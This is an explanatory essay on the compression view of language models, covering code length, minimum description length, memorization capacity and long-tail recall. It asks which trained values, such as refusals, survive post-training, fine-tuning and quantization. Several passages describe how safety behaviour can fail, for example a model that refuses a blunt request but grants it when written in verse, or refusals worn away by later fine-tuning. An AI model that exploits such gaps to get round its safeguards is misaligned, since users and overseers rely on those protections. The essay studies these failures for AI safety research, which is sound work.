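# What the compression view of language models predicts about which trained values survive

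## In what sense is a language model a compression of its training data?

The compression view of language models holds that training compresses an enormous body of text into a much smaller set of numbers, the model's weights. In this view, training keeps whatever lowers prediction error most for each bit stored and discards the rest. This is relevant to AI safety because developers also train models to have certain values, such as telling the truth or refusing to help with weapons, and they do much of this near the end of training with comparatively little data. If a model is a compressed copy of its data, the compression view should imply something about which of those values the model keeps, which it distorts and which it loses under later training.

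People who call a language model a compression of its training data can mean two things by it, and the two are easily confused. The first is that a model's predictions can drive a lossless compressor, a program that shrinks a file and later restores it exactly. This is a theorem, and measurements support it. The second is that the weights alone are a lossy copy of the training data, from which nobody could rebuild more than an approximation. This claim became popular as an analogy, though simple arithmetic supports much of it.

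### Why the training loss is a code length

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* chapter explains. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training text.

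That logarithm is also a length. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. The sensible scheme gives short codes to tokens the model expects and long codes to tokens it does not. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits (because 2³ = 8), and a one-in-a-million token costs about 20. The code length of a text is the sum of these costs:

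code length = −log₂ p(token 1) − log₂ p(token 2 | token 1) − …

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the same token with probability 1/8 takes 2.08 nats to encode. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use both units in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and convert nats to bits by dividing by ln 2.

The ideal code length for most tokens is not a whole number of bits, but a message can only contain whole bits. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. The sender starts with the full interval and narrows it token by token, keeping a fraction equal to each token's probability. If the first token has probability 0.45, the interval shrinks to 0 to 0.45. If the next has probability 0.6, the interval shrinks to 60% of that width. The final width equals the probability of the entire text, and specifying a number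 inside an interval of width *w* takes about −log₂ *w* bits. Rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message. The receiver runs the same model to reproduce the intervals and recover the text exactly.

There is a floor to all this. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that no code can on average use fewer bits than the entropy of the source, a measure of how unpredictable the text really is. A model whose probabilities are off pays more, and the surplus has a name, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a true distribution *P* and a model *Q* it is

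D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the answer to some question is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, but a model gives "yes" a probability of only 1/8. An ideal code would use 1 bit per answer. A code built on the model uses 3 bits for each "yes" and 0.19 for each "no", or 1.6 on average. The extra 0.6 bits is the KL divergence from the data to the model. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.46 bits, so the direction matters and KL divergence is not a true distance. Since the entropy of the training text is fixed, lowering the loss is the same as reducing the KL divergence from the data to the model. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how far later training has moved a model from its starting point.

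### A lossless compressor and a lossy record

The usual reference for the lossless claim is *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, although they trace the equivalence between prediction and compression back to Shannon. They split a gigabyte of Wikipedia into pieces of 2,048 bytes and coded it with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). This compressed the text to 8.3% of its original size. The standard program gzip compressed the whole file to 32.3%, and the same short pieces to 48.1%. In general, a model that predicts a text better, and so has lower loss on it, can compress it into fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains.

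The receiver also needs the model to decode the text. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, and when Delétang and colleagues include them, the compressed gigabyte comes to 14,008% of its original size. (The minimum description length principle is based on totals of this kind, model plus coded data.) The experiment would also work on text outside the training data, such as an article published this morning. So the lossless result shows that the model predicts well, but it doesn't by itself show what the weights retain of the training text.

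*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an open model of about 7 billion parameters trained on some 22 trillion tokens. At four bytes a token, that is 88 terabytes of text. The finished weights take up 18 gigabytes, making them nearly five thousand times smaller. Even if the weights stored only training text, they would have about one bit for every 150 tokens.

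The two claims fit together because a lossless archive of that corpus would need both the weights and the data to correct the model's predictions wherever they are wrong. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, put the coded size of familiar text at roughly a tenth of the original. At that ratio, the corrections would take up nearly 9 terabytes, about five hundred times the size of the weights. The ratio comes from text like Wikipedia, and the K2 corpus includes code and about 10 trillion machine-written tokens, so the estimate could be off by a factor of several, but the corrections would still be much larger than the weights. People download only the weights, which are lossy without the corrections.

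Ted Chiang made this version of the idea famous in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine losing the internet and having to save all of its text on a server with one per cent of the space required. The only way is to store statistical regularities and reconstruct the gist on demand. We should then expect invented facts, the text equivalent of the smudges in an over-compressed photograph.

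Parts of Chiang's essay have not held up. He writes that an exact sequence will never be found in such a copy, but the sizes don't imply this. At an average of one bit per 150 tokens, a model could still store some passages word for word by using almost no bits on others. He also wrote that his analogy would stop applying if models produced text good enough to train new models on. *K2-Horizon*, with those 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its pretraining data, seems to meet that condition. This counts against his comparison with photocopies of photocopies, but not against the argument from size.

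*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes using a trained model as a lossless compressor from viewing training itself as lossy compression. Only the second view can imply much about values, because it concerns what the weights retain.

### Rate and distortion

In lossy compression, such as saving a photograph as a JPEG, a smaller file means a rougher picture. Information theorists call the number of bits kept the rate, and the error in the reconstruction the distortion. For any data and any measure of distortion, there is a lowest rate that keeps the error within a given level.

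The measure of distortion largely determines what lossy compression discards. JPEG files leave out small variations of colour because human eyes hardly register them, and MP3 files drop frequencies that most people cannot hear. Chiang gives an example of a measure that suits its purpose badly. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored one image for patches that looked alike and reused it. The damage was slight when measured in black and white dots, but it was serious for anyone reading the plan, and harder to notice than a blur.

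Pretraining also has a distortion measure, the loss, which is the number of extra bits per token averaged over the corpus. No one designed it with values in mind, and a misplaced comma can add as many bits as a missing "not". Whether a model has kept what people care about is a separate question and is hard to score. Rinberg and colleagues note that a lossless compressor can be judged on size alone, while a lossy one must also be judged on how much meaning it preserves. A compressed photograph can be scored against the original, but a reworded answer may differ from its source in every sentence and be just as good.

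### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token across web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The resulting base model continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. The boundary between pretraining and assistant training has become less clean, however. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) follows 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

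Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations with the same loss as before, so the code-length reading still holds, and the model becomes a better compressor of good answers. Reinforcement learning from preferences works differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, used at OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers used those rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts.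 Many developers now add reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for instance whether code passes its tests.

In reinforcement learning there is no fixed text to encode, so the loss is no longer a code length. Developers have often subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model and a saved earlier copy. Lambert explains the effect in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores a point more than another, β = 1 raises its relative odds by a factor of 2.7, and β = 0.1 by a factor of about 22,000. Training with this penalty still minimizes a KL divergence, but the target is a reweighted version of the old model, for which no dataset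 exists. Several 2026 recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. The compression view therefore applies most directly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and more loosely to reinforcement learning.

Post-training data is usually much smaller than pretraining data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collects the sizes for two open model families, and *K2-Horizon* adds more recent figures.

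| Model | Pretraining tokens | Post-training tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 8 trillion | 37.5 billion | 213 to 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 45 billion | 132 to 1 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 22 trillion | 250 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) | 88 to 1 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 330 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) | 46 to 1 |

Much of this smaller dataset has little to do with values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 recipe includes 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. About 228,000 of the examples teach the use of software tools, and another 186,000 teach Python algorithms. Still, token counts are a poor measure of influence. Post-training comes last, and Conklin and colleagues suggest, from measurements on open models, that pretraining does the broad compression and post-training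 edits the result.

### Trained values and three senses of survival

Here, a trained value is a disposition that training was meant to instil. Ouyang and colleagues aimed for models that were helpful, honest and harmless, but noted that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group of labelers and researchers, which are narrower than human values at large. The evidence that a model has a trained value is what it does across many situations. Whether it admits a mistake in the middle of a long coding task is a better test of honesty than whether it describes itself as honest, which shows only that it can produce the description.

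Saying that a trained value survives can mean three things. The most basic is that the model learned the value faithfully. Developers write examples of a disposition they have in mind, and training turns the examples into changes in the weights. If the model refuses dangerous requests in plain English but grants them when they are written in verse, part of the disposition was lost in this process, before anyone modified the model again.

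Whether a value survives also depends on later training. Companies fine-tune models for medicine or customer service, and anyone with open weights can do the same. This training changes the same weights that hold the old behaviour. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues used KL divergence on the new task to measure how far a model had drifted from its starting point, and that this drift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot. Their results concern skills on earlier tasks and may not hold for a refusal or a habit of candour.

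Developers also routinely compress the weights themselves, in the everyday sense of the word. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, and pruning deletes some weights. The six models of *K2-Horizon* came with 23 quantized builds, some using 4 bits per weight instead of 16, so that they fit on laptops and phones. Developers may run their safety tests on the full-precision model while many users run one of the smaller copies. A habit of refusal could survive quantization but disappear after an afternoon of fine-tuning on customer emails, or the reverse.

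## What does the compression view predict about which values survive?

On the compression view, a model is a compressed copy of its data. To predict anything about refusals or candour, the view also needs a rule for which regularities are worth the bits they take up. The usual rule is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978.

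### When an exception pays for itself

MDL treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The simplest version, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls "crude", uses a two-part code. A sender first describes a hypothesis and then describes the data with its help. With *M* for the hypothesis, or model, and *D* for the data, the best model is the one that minimizes

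L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to encode the data using the model. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to correct. A curve that wiggles through every point leaves no errors, but its coefficients take more bits to describe than they save. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total.

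The same calculation applies to an assistant. Suppose a model has learned to answer whatever the user asks, but its developers want it to refuse to help with weapons. Without this exception, the model gives a refusal a probability of 1/16, so each refusal in the training data takes 4 bits to encode. With the exception, refusals of weapons requests are almost certain and take almost no bits. If the exception takes 120 bits to specify and saves 4 bits each time it applies, it shortens the total description only if it applies more than 30 times. In a training set with 25 such requests, the shortest description omits the exception and treats the refusals as noise. With 100 requests, the exception saves 400 bits, more than the 120 needed to specify it, so the shortest description includes it.

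These numbers are invented, but psychologists have done the same calculation for children learning English. Children hear "I'm gonna leave" and never "I'm gonna the store", and adults rarely correct them for saying the second. A grammar that forbids the second sentence is longer, but it describes real speech in fewer bits. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) compares such a restriction to an energy-saving appliance, which costs more to buy and saves money overall only if it is used enough.

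Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010) used this reasoning in an earlier paper, *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, to estimate how long 17 such restrictions should take to learn. They divided the extra length of each rule by its saving per occurrence, and looked up how often the construction appears in a corpus of 385 million words. By their estimates, some restrictions are learnable within a few years, but one, on contracting "want to", would take 3,800 years, which suggests that the method can be badly wrong on individual cases. The estimates still correlated with how strongly 97 native speakers objected to the forbidden sentences (0.35), while raw frequency did not (−0.08). This is weak support, because with 17 constructions a correlation of 0.35 would normally have a p-value near 0.17. The paper gives 0.0045, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

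The weapons example also treats the exception on its own, as if storage were unlimited. A real model has a fixed number of weights, so storing one thing leaves less room for others. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, its accuracy stayed near zero even after about 3,000 passes over each biography.

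Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model with limited storage lowers its loss most by using each bit where it saves most. Suppose an exception takes up *C* bits and saves Δ bits on a share π of *n* training examples. With unlimited storage, it is worth learning once nπΔ is greater than *C*, so enough data always makes it worth learning. With limited storage, πΔ/C has to exceed what the same bit would save elsewhere, whatever the value of *n*. More training on the same mixture then does not help, but a larger share of exceptions in the mixture or a larger model does. The 30% threshold itself should not carry over to refusals, because biographies are arbitrary facts that a model can only memorize one by one.

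### What the pretrained model already has

An exception takes fewer bits to specify if the model already has the concepts it involves. Information theorists write conditional description length as K(x | y), which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y* as input. Here *y* is the pretrained model and *x* is the same model with the new value added.

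A base model's training data includes text about weapons, people who turn down requests, and the reasons they give. Later training may only have to select a combination of things the model can already represent. Selecting one of *m* equally likely options takes log₂ *m* bits, so 20 bits are enough to pick one out of about a million. If the weapons exception takes 20 bits to describe instead of 120, including it shortens the total description when there are more than 5 occurrences, rather than more than 30.

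Very few examples may be enough to make the selection. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner that is unsure which of many rules governs its data. They call an example diagnostic if only one of the rules is consistent with it. Suppose the learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so that answer has a code length of 10 bits. If the answer is "yes", it also removes all 10 bits of the learner's uncertainty about the rule. They give a more familiar case too, the question "What is 2 + 2?", where "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct responses. A pretrained model can give either, and one example may show which kind the developers want.

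Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection takes little information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. That result is about task performance, and selecting a value might take more. A drawback is that if 20 bits can select refusal, a similar number can probably select compliance, because the base model can represent that too.

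### Measuring the cost by prequential coding

Nobody can read L(M) directly from a network with billions of weights. Counting the bits needed to write out every weight gives a figure that is far too large, as *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Sending its 60,000 labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network at 32 bits per weight takes more than 8.6 million bits, not including the labels. A "variational" code, which stores each weight only as precisely as the task requires, reduced the total for weights and labels to 22,200 bits, and prequential coding reduced it to 4,100.

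Prequential (predictive sequential) coding transmits data without sending the model's weights. Suppose Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have the same starting model and the same training algorithm. Alice encodes the first answer using the starting model's probabilities, and Bob decodes it. Both then train their copies on that answer and use the updated model for the next one. By the end Bob has all the answers, and he also has the trained model because he has repeated every step of its training. The total message length is the sum of the model's losses on each answer, measured just before it trained on that answer.

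Some of those bits pay for what the model learned, and the rest for detail that no amount of training would make predictable. Donoway and colleagues separate the two with a quantity they call Excess Description Length, or EDL:

EDL = (prequential code length of *n* training examples) − *n* × (average loss of the final model on new examples)

If Alice's message takes 900 bits for 1,000 examples, and the final model needs 0.5 bits for each new example of the same kind, the EDL is 900 − 500 = 400 bits. On a graph of the loss during the first pass through the data, the EDL is roughly the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss on refusals falls in a straight line from 4 bits to zero over 60 examples, the area is about 120 bits. If it falls over 10 examples, the area is about 20 bits. The two bit counts in the weapons example could therefore describe the same exception, learned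 by a model without the relevant concepts and by a model with them.

EDL counts only learning that carries over to new cases. A network trained on random labels can memorize them all, but it predicts new labels no better than before, so the expected EDL is zero. Refusals that followed no pattern, say because the people writing them disagreed, would also add nothing to EDL.

The link between a code for answers and the size of a model is less obvious. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) supply part of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They study a close relative of EDL that subtracts the final model's loss on the training data instead of on new data. They prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, this quantity is on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. So far the theory covers only supervised learning, and Donoway and colleagues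 leave reinforcement learning to future work. They also stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not understanding. For example, a model could absorb all the bits needed to produce refusals while only matching keywords.

### What the loss leaves out

Another of Donoway and colleagues' toy models concerns rules that apply only to some inputs. If a rule saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs, learning it lowers the expected loss by about πΔ bits per example. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for help with a weapon. Learning an exception that saves 4 bits on each of these requests then lowers the expected loss by 0.0004 bits per example. Learning a formatting habit that saves 0.01 bits on every reply lowers it by 25 times as much.

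The main consequence of the compression view for values is that the training loss, acting as the distortion measure, weights a rare value by how often it applies and how many bits it saves, regardless of its moral importance. If requests for nerve agents and questions about the plural of "octopus" are equally common, and the right answer is equally surprising in both cases, the loss gives both equal weight.

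Conklin and colleagues build their account of training on a formula with the same property. In the information bottleneck, as this theory is called, the best internal representation *Z* of a text *X* minimizes

I(X; Z) − β · I(Y; Z)

The first term is the number of bits *Z* keeps about the text so far, and the second is the number it carries about *Y*, the text that follows. The constant β sets the weight on prediction. Information that does not help predict *Y* adds to the first term without adding to the second, so keeping it only makes the objective worse. The paper's measurements on Olmo 2 7B fit this picture. During pretraining, the model's representations first took in more information and then shed what was irrelevant to prediction. These measurements are of the model's internal activity, so they are only indirect evidence about what its weights store.

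A model can still retain information about values. Much of it helps with prediction, since a model without information about what people approve of will predict their writing badly. Conklin and colleagues found that, across 47 models, those whose representations held more information about which answers people prefer also did better on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.76).

How often a value applies also depends on how broadly the model has learned it. Forty prohibitions at 20 bits each would take 800 bits, while a single principle that implied all forty might take 120 and would save bits whenever any of them applied. So a broad concern for people's safety could be worth storing even if each prohibition alone was not.

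Developers can change the weighting as well. They can add examples of the rare case, count errors on it more heavily, or, in reinforcement learning, heavily penalize one kind of answer. Each of these changes the data or the distortion measure, and so changes which values the compression view predicts will survive.

### Five predictions

The compression view leads to five predictions that experiments could contradict. Each compares values that are otherwise similar.

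1. Values that lower the loss on a larger share of the training data survive better. Models should learn common dispositions more faithfully than rare ones, and keep them longer if later training data also exercise them. It would count against the view if a small model learned a rule that applied to one example in 100,000 as reliably as an equally complex rule that applied to one in 100.

2. Values that the pretrained model can already represent take fewer examples to instil. "Refuse to help with weapons" should need far fewer than "refuse any question whose third word begins with M", although both are short sentences in English. If the two needed equally many, conditional description length would be a poor guide to training.

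3. Post-training makes the smallest change that fits its examples. Suppose every refusal in the training set answers a blunt request in plain English. Refusing when certain words appear may then be a smaller change than refusing to cause harm, and the model will grant the same request in verse. Evidence against this would be models that regularly learned the intended rule when a shorter one fitted the examples equally well.

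4. Further training pulls a model back toward its larger dataset. When later training weakens a value, the behaviour that replaces it should resemble what pretraining made likely, a tendency that some researchers call elasticity. The pull should also be stronger the more the pretraining data outweighed the post-training data. Drift in unrelated directions would count against the prediction, and so would a pull that ignored the ratio.

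5. When someone compresses the weights, rarely used values fail early. Shrinking a model should damage its refusals before its grammar. The prediction fails if refusals hold up while everyday abilities decline, or if everything declines together.

The prediction about the smallest change has some formal backing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study an ideal learner that always chooses the shortest rule consistent with its examples. Such a learner does well on new cases of the same kind. If the true rule takes 120 bits and the learner has seen 10,000 random examples, their bound puts its error rate below 0.9% with 95% confidence.

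The bound does not cover cases that differ in kind from the training data. In one of their examples, a model learns to solve nested problems from written-out solutions. The answer to an inner problem stays visible and equals the final answer throughout the training data, so the model can learn to copy it. They prove that such a model can be perfect on full solutions and still fail when given the inner problem alone. A refusal that depends on wording would be the same sort of failure. However, training need not find the shortest rule. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a short solution to one task by hand that standard optimizers missed.

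Reversion toward pretraining is harder to derive from the compression view. The loss in later training covers only the new data, so the pretraining text no longer directly affects the updates. The prediction follows only if the weights stand in for the old data, so that a change consistent with pretraining takes fewer bits to specify than other changes. This is a plausible but additional assumption. The view also doesn't explain why a value should fade in a model with spare capacity. If it fades anyway, the cause is probably how gradient descent works.

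The prediction about compressed weights also assumes that the compression method discards whatever saves the fewest bits. An ideal lossy compressor would do that, but simple rounding treats all weights alike, whatever they are for.

### Can the view be fitted to any result?

Two of these predictions can conflict. A model rarely needs to refuse to help with weapons, which makes that value less likely to survive, but a pretrained model can probably represent it with little extra information, which makes it more likely to survive. After the fact, someone could therefore explain the value's loss by its rarity or its survival by how little information it requires.

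This is part of a more general objection to description length, which is that a rule that is long in one code can be short in another. In Blier and Ollivier's experiment, the choice of code changed the description length for networks of similar accuracy by a factor of more than two thousand. If a value survives, a defender of the compression view can pick a code in which it is short. Grünwald concedes that with two-part codes the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

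Mathematics limits this freedom somewhat. No code can give every rule a short description, because at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. The invariance theorem also states that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, whatever the data. The constant is negligible for a large enough dataset, but a trained value might take only tens or hundreds of bits to describe, and the constant could easily be larger. Shaw and colleagues prove that codes with a similar guarantee exist for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but that guarantee also holds only up to a constant.

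Estimates of which values take more bits to encode may be more reliable than estimates of how many bits each one takes. In their study of English grammar, Hsu and colleagues first assumed that a child's grammar draws on 100,000 symbols and then tried 200. Every learning time roughly halved, as expected if each symbol takes about 8 bits instead of 17, but the ranking of constructions by learning time stayed the same. A different kind of code might also have changed the ranking.

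Grünwald's own remedy is a refined version of MDL that penalizes each family of models for its flexibility instead of encoding individual hypotheses. Flexibility here means roughly how many distinguishable patterns the family can fit. This removes the arbitrary choice, but only for a limited number of well-behaved statistical models. The method is much harder to apply to large neural networks, for which prequential coding is more practical.

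Prequential coding requires choosing a training procedure instead of a code. Alice and Bob must agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer and its settings, and a different learning rate can change how many bits it takes to encode the same value. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence on the procedure desirable, since some procedures extract more from the same data, and they advise holding the procedure fixed in any comparison. Finzi and colleagues argue more broadly that the information in data depends on the observer's computing power. For example, a short program can produce the output of a good random-number generator, but no learner with realistic resources can find the pattern. A value could likewise have a short description that a particular model has no practical way to learn.

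Even with a fixed procedure, the argument could be circular. EDL is calculated from the loss curve of the same training run that instils the value, so "values with low EDL are learned quickly" is close to true by definition. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure EDL in one setting and use it to predict survival in another. They could fix the pretrained model, training algorithm and data order, train in a dozen values, and record the EDL of each. They would then use those figures to predict which values would survive fine-tuning on unrelated text or rounding the weights to 4 bits. The predictions should also be more accurate than ones based on frequency alone, the comparison Hsu and colleagues made for English grammar.

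## Do models lose what they rarely see?

The compression view predicts that models learn common dispositions more faithfully than rare ones. This could happen because a model has no capacity left in its weights for a rare disposition, or because it has capacity but might lower its loss more by using those bits for something else. Researchers have measured capacity directly by training models on increasing amounts of data until they could store no more.

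### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Memorization is hard to measure on ordinary text because a model can often predict a sentence it has never seen. If it completes "17 + 25 =" correctly, it may have stored that line or learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training on random data. They drew every token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carried 704 bits. Learning one random sequence doesn't help a model predict another. If a trained model can encode one of its training sequences in 300 bits, it must have stored the other 404 during training.

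Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each. The models memorized the small datasets completely. On larger ones, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. Capacity across models was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each weight stored no data. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss weights that would store more.

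When trained on real text, the same models memorized individual passages until they had roughly reached their capacity. When the dataset exceeded that capacity, they stored less about each passage and began to predict new text better. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. The compression view predicts this, because storing a pattern that many passages share saves more bits than storing the wording of any one of them. A disposition shared by thousands of examples should therefore be more likely to survive than the details of a single example.

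In researchers' measurements, facts take up more room than random tokens. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other attributes, and trained models on short biographies with varied wording. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. They could also use the stored facts to answer questions, which reciting a string does not require.

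In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They showed very small models each fact up to 40,000 times and found that the number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width (the length of the vectors it computes with). But measuring a model's size by its width leaves out the embedding table, which holds one vector for every word in the vocabulary and made up 99% of all parameters in their largest experiment. When they counted all parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, about what Allen-Zhu and Li had found.

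Many developers fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small add-on called an adapter, usually a LoRA. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token experiment with adapters on a model of 2.2 million parameters. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, while the same model stored 3.95 when all its weights were trained. At equal size, adapters on feed-forward layers stored about 50% more than adapters on attention layers.

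The lowest figure is 0.785 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026) got it in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* by training small transformers to memorize random answers to arithmetic questions.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
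| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | about 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

The highest figure is about five times the lowest. Capacity evidently depends on the architecture, the length of training and the kind of data, so a calculation that works only at 3.6 bits would be of little use.

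### How often does a fact have to appear?

The classic evidence on frequency comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

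Human annotators, who had the relevant Wikipedia pages in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on what remained. Its accuracy fell most on the questions that had originally had many documents, so frequency was at least part of the cause.

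Much larger models show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, and for 16 models of known size they fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the curve gives 0.58 on climate change (1.2 million works) and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). The coefficients imply that a model ten times larger can do equally well on a topic about 1,600 times rarer. The gap between common and rare topics remains even in the largest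 model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the weakest models, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. The Xerox copier that reused one room's area for all three rooms made a similar error. Both systems replaced something they had failed to keep with something common. If values behave like this, a model that has lost a rare value should do what it usually does in similar situations, and its answer may look normal.

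The curve accounts for only 60% of the variation in quality, and Smith and colleagues did not control what any model saw in training. Their measure of frequency is also ambiguous, because a topic with more papers has both more facts to learn and more mentions of each fact.

Newer training methods don't seem to have greatly reduced the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 factual questions to many models. Among 93 open models, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The test's design accounts for part of that increase, because Li sorted the questions by which of six progressively larger models could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The comparison over time is less open to this objection. Among 100 open models released between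 September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not answer a significantly greater share of the questions correctly than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have been quickly catching up with much larger ones.

Li explains the difference by saying that a skill is a procedure, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, while the founding year of a museum has to be stored as it is. A value could be stored as facts, such as a list of forbidden chemicals, or as something closer to a skill, such as a habit of asking who could get hurt. The habit would also cover cases that no list mentions. Studies of factual recall may therefore make the prospects for values look worse than they are.

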